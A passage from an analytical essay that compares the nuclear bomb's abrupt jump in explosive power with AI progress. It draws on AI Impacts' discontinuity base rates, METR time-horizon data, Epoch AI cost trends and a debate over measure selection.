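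The jump in time per target depends on how many bombs there are. Some Air Forces officers said that two days of routine bombing could have done the damage at Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but replied that the 500 or more bombers needed for this could destroy 500 or more cities in the same time if each carried an atomic bomb. But the United States was making fewer than one bomb a month in the year after the war. Once it had used its first few, it could have destroyed cities much faster with conventional bombing. Time per target reflects the shock of one plane destroying a city in a day, but the sustained rate improved only as the stockpile grew in the late 1940s.

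Other commenters doubted that the aircraft would have reached their targets. The B-29 was slow compared with the new jet fighters, and one commenter thought it unclear whether the United States could have dropped even one nuclear bomb on the Soviet Union in those years. Arnold had the same worry about air superiority, and it applies to every measure that counts destroyed targets.

### Choosing a measure after the fact

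With so many measures available, a researcher who wants to find smooth progress can probably find it in one of them. An anonymous commenter made this objection in 2022 on the online forum LessWrong, under a post by Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts about common patterns in the history of invention. The commenter complained that people had managed to find one measure, explosive yield per dollar, on which early nuclear bombs were comparable to conventional ones. If the claim is only that every invention continues a past trend on some measure over some period, almost nothing could disprove it, and it explains nothing.

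The commenter argued that physics was a much better guide. When a uranium nucleus splits, the pieces weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass appears as energy. People could have seen how important nuclear weapons would be by comparing those masses, but not by charting improvements in conventional explosives.

Korzekwa replied that the first version of a technology is usually of little practical use, but that this is not a law, and he thought he could explain why nuclear weapons were an exception. The Hiroshima bomb used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers had a strong reason to get a useful weapon on the first try. The laser had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources, but the first laser was not very useful, which Korzekwa attributed to the low cost of building one and trying again.

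The commenter is right that finding one smooth measure proves little, because an abrupt one is just as easy to find. The commenter's example was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which they said cut the delay in communication more than ten-million-fold. That may be true for a single electrical signal, but by Korzekwa's account the cable took a day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets. Ships took a week or two, so the gain for a complete message was about tenfold.

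Grace did, however, give a reason for choosing explosive power per dollar that doesn't depend on the result, which is that people may want explosives to be cheap rather than light. But she also wrote that finding measures that don't change abruptly could help with forecasting, and the objection is stronger here, because a forecaster would have to know in advance which measure would stay smooth. Someone who correctly predicted in 1940 that a ton of explosive power would cost about the same in 1945 would still not have known that one aircraft would be able to destroy a city.

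AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* notes that researchers can define arbitrarily many similar trends, so the number of events that caused jumps is more interesting than the number of trends that jumped. Under this rule the bomb counts once, and its unremarkable explosive power per dollar does not cancel its jump in explosive power per kilogram. The rule prevents double counting, but an event is still more likely to qualify if researchers examine more measures of it.

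The case for physics also relies on hindsight. The commenter suggested that scientists could have compared the masses in the early twentieth century, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Grace notes that even physicists did not generally think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before their use. The commenter's claim that the bomb was about a million times as energy-dense as chemical explosives is also wrong for the first weapons. The Hiroshima bomb was only a few thousand times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, according to *kilotons per kilogram* (2013), although its uranium held about 17 million times as much energy as the same mass of TNT. Physics showed how much energy was available, but the power of the first bomb also depended on engineering, and its price on how hard it was to separate uranium and make plutonium.

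After 1938, physics was nevertheless the better guide to whether a city-destroying bomb was possible. AI Impacts makes a similar concession about the second transatlantic telegraph cable, which was nearly as large an advance over the first as the first had been over sending mail by ship. Its *Description vs simulated prediction* argues that a line through the data is the right way to describe such progress afterwards, but a forecaster at the time would have done better to ask how long it would take to get a normal cable working, or when someone would pay for the next attempt.

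Korzekwa's comparison with the laser also shows that energy density alone cannot explain why the bomb was so powerful from the start. Both technologies had an enormous physical advantage over what came before, but early lasers were weak. His explanation is that expensive materials forced the bomb's designers to skip the weak early versions. This is plausible, although two cases are not enough to establish it. If he is right, the bomb's high cost was part of the reason its power appeared so abruptly.

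## What does the case say about the chance of abrupt progress in AI?

If explosive power per dollar moved smoothly in 1945 for some general reason, the same reason might apply to AI. Grace suggested two such reasons. The first is that people take up projects as soon as they are worth the cost. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, a project that is a great bargain this year was already a good one last year, so somebody would have done it then. New technologies could still be suddenly very powerful, but only if they were also very expensive. The bomb seems to fit this pattern, because it was both.

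Grace rejected this explanation for the bomb. It would hold only if people had considered nuclear weapons earlier and decided that they weren't yet worth the money, but nobody had. Once governments took the idea seriously, they judged it worth a significant share of national output.

Her second explanation is that people search hardest for improvements in what they value most, and can usually find many small ones. If buyers of explosives care more about cost than weight, cost should improve in small steps, while power per kilogram may barely change for centuries and then jump. The nuclear case doesn't give this much support, although Grace thought it gave some. The Manhattan Project wasn't looking for cheap explosives, and no amount of searching for cheaper TNT would have kept the costs of nuclear and conventional explosive power close. If enrichment had been a hundred times easier, explosive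 power per dollar would probably have jumped too.

The first explanation suits AI better than it suits the bomb. Companies have weighed investments in AI for decades, and they now raise their spending every year. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If an ability is a bargain at this year's scale, it was probably worth attempting at last year's. But an unexpected discovery, like that of fission in 1938, could still produce a jump.

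### How often technologies jumped

AI Impacts' wider study of 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology provides a base rate, or starting estimate, for abrupt progress. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one discontinuity that was both robust and large, meaning it equaled at least a century of progress at the previous rate. These discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but accounted for about 14% of all progress.

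The rates differ so much because one measures how often jumps happen and the other measures how much progress comes from them. At 0.1% a year, the starting estimate for the chance that a particular trend will jump in the next decade is about 1%. For someone who expects AI to reach human ability eventually, the starting estimate for the chance that this advance will come in a jump is 14%. If a technology gains one unit a year for a thousand years and also makes a single jump of 163 units, the jump falls in 1% of the decades but accounts for 14% of the total progress (163 ÷ 1,163).

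Because AI moves so fast, the estimated chance of a jump depends heavily on whether we use the rate per data point or the rate per year. About 1.4% of new data points in the study were large robust jumps. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists eleven models that set the state of the art on its software tasks between early 2023 and late 2025. At 1.4% each, the chance of at least one jump among them would be 14%. Using the rate per year instead gives 0.3%. Nobody knows whether the chance of a jump grows with time or with the number of attempts.

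AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound because of how it chose the trends. It says it collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly, then chose among them partly by how likely they seemed to contain jumps. A random sample would presumably show fewer.

Some of the errors make the yearly rate too low. The researchers covered several trends for only a limited period, and others include thousands of years with hardly any data. Eleven of the fourteen large robust jumps came after 1800. If all 38 trends had covered the whole period from 1800 to 2020, the rate would be 0.13% a year. If they covered half of that period on average, the rate would be 0.26%, and the ten-year chance would be nearly 3%.

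The type of measure makes a bigger difference. Of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, 11 had a large discontinuity, robust or not. None of the six measures of how well a product does its main job, such as cotton ginned per worker per day, had one. This supports Grace's second explanation better than the cost of the bomb does, although AI Impacts notes that product features may be easier to measure, so jumps in them are easier to find.

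If Grace is right, progress should be smoother still in value proxies, the group's name for measures that roughly capture net worth with costs included. The study had only three of them, and none showed a jump of any size. But one was explosive power per dollar, which could hardly have shown a jump without a series of earlier prices. Another was the real price of books, which fell sharply after the invention of printing but had apparently fallen about as much when paper replaced parchment, and the data are poor. Three trends would be weak evidence even with perfect data, because if value proxies were as likely as other trends to contain a large robust jump, there would still be a 31% chance that none of the three did.

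### The weapon and the pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a well-known comparison between AI and a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor. Adding uranium to a pile does little until the pile reaches critical mass, after which the reaction can grow much faster than people assembled the pile. Similarly, AI might improve slowly until it is good enough to improve itself, and then improve very quickly. This comparison is not based on the history of explosives.

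Grace pointed out that a nuclear pile going critical is a different event from the arrival of nuclear weapons. The weapons' jump in explosive power per dollar came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and she saw no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI. The jump of seven thousand years is therefore no evidence that AI progress will accelerate like the chain reaction in a pile.

Evidence for Yudkowsky's comparison has to come from AI research itself, and some now exists. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders cannot properly check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration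 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A factor of two would mean that AI progress already speeds up further progress, but not necessarily that it has passed a critical point. A pile below critical mass also multiplies neutrons. If each neutron leads to half a new one on average, the pile produces twice as many neutrons as a steady outside source supplies (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), including those from the source, but the reaction dies out once the source is removed. The question for AI is whether the multiplication keeps rising as the models improve, which a single estimate can't show.

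### Are first versions usually poor?

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives more examples of first versions that were of little practical use. Korzekwa thinks this is the usual pattern, which would mean a gentler start for AI. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save its first patient. Inventors can get something to work at all more easily if they ignore everything else that would make it useful, and they then learn from the crude version how to build a better one.

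The bomb is the clearest exception to this pattern that Korzekwa knows of. He cites the scarcity of the material and the need for speed and secrecy, which drove the Manhattan Project's scientists and engineers to solve many practical problems before they tested any device. Without the pressure for speed and secrecy, he thinks, they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. This is one of four patterns he proposes, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

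If AI follows the usual pattern, important new methods will first appear in poor systems, which will then improve very quickly. Korzekwa acknowledges that a multi-billion-dollar government effort might produce a first version that is already dangerous. Some AI companies now have budgets of that size, and they are in a hurry. But they are under less pressure to skip weak versions than bomb makers were, because they can test an idea on a small model that still works to some degree, whereas a bomb with too little plutonium produces no nuclear explosion.

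An important objection to this comparison is that software, unlike bombs, can be copied immediately. The United States still had only nine bombs a year after Nagasaki, because the material for each one took weeks to produce. A company that has trained a useful model can run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A modest improvement over the previous model could therefore have abrupt effects, because so many copies would start work in the same week. This would not show up as a jump in any of AI Impacts' measures of performance.

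### Has AI capability jumped?

The 2020 study included two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018, so a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead, though the trend before it covered just two years. Neither trend involves the language models that dominate AI today.

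For those models, the most useful series is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

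This looks like a jump. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought her software forecasts much too conservative. AI Impacts' method gives a much less dramatic answer:

- Earlier trend: 320 ÷ 3.5 is 6.5 doublings. They took 986 days, or 151 days each.
- Size of the new step: 720 ÷ 320 is 1.17 doublings.
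- Time the old trend would have needed: 1.17 × 151, or 177 days. Subtracting the 73 days that actually passed leaves 104 days.

Opus 4.6 was therefore about three and a half months ahead of the trend. The estimate of its horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the top of that range gives a jump of less than two years.

| Earlier trend | Doubling time | Jump if the horizon was 12 hours | Jump if it was 66 hours |
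|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit from 2019 | 196 days | 5 months | 1.7 years |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 151 days | 3.4 months | 1.3 years |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, 60 minutes) to Opus 4.5 | 113 days | 2 months | 11 months |
| METR's fit from 2024 | 89 days | 1 month | 8 months |

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that starts with GPT-4 includes the easier range, so it might make later progress look too ordinary. But horizons grew even faster over the harder range, as the row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows. The trend is also more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%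 in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

No realistic model could have counted as a discontinuity in this series. To be even a moderate one, which means ten years ahead of the trend, Opus 4.6 would have needed a time horizon of about 140 million hours, or roughly 70,000 years of full-time work by one person. Fat Man's 2,500-fold advantage over the best chemical explosive is equivalent to less than five years of progress at this pace, compared with seven thousand years at the earlier pace of progress in explosives.

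AI Impacts' base rate for hundred-year jumps therefore gives little reassurance about AI. A three-year jump in METR's series would multiply the horizon by about 150. Starting from 12 hours, such a jump would take models from tasks that fill a long day to ones that fill most of a working year, yet it would be too small to count even as moderate under the study's method.

### Faster progress and falling prices

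AI capability has also broken from its trend by speeding up. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, rose by 6 points a year until September 2024 and has risen by 14 a year since. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second release, o1, scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken a year, so o1 came about nine months early.

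A separate analysis by Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

In AI Impacts' data, sharp changes in the rate of progress usually came with sudden jumps, or discontinuities. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change, and in fourteen of those trends at least one such change coincided with a jump. AI's growth rate has changed without a jump on that scale, though it would have been almost impossible for such a jump to register.

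The growth has continued since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's series with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful.

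The cost of a given level of AI performance is the closer parallel to explosive power per dollar, and it has also fallen very fast. According to Epoch AI, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and prices for other levels of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would persist. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. Both series track what users pay, which can fall without technical progress if sellers accept lower profits.

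The price of computing power has moved less evenly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year from 2023, but it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That doubling equals about 1.7 years of progress at the average rate, and it took many months.

None of this shows a discontinuity in cost, but as with capability, only an enormous one would be detectable. Using AI Impacts' price for TNT, Oppenheimer's $1 million bomb would have made explosive power about sixteen times cheaper, which might have been a large discontinuity. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, AI prices fall that far in 14 to 21 months.
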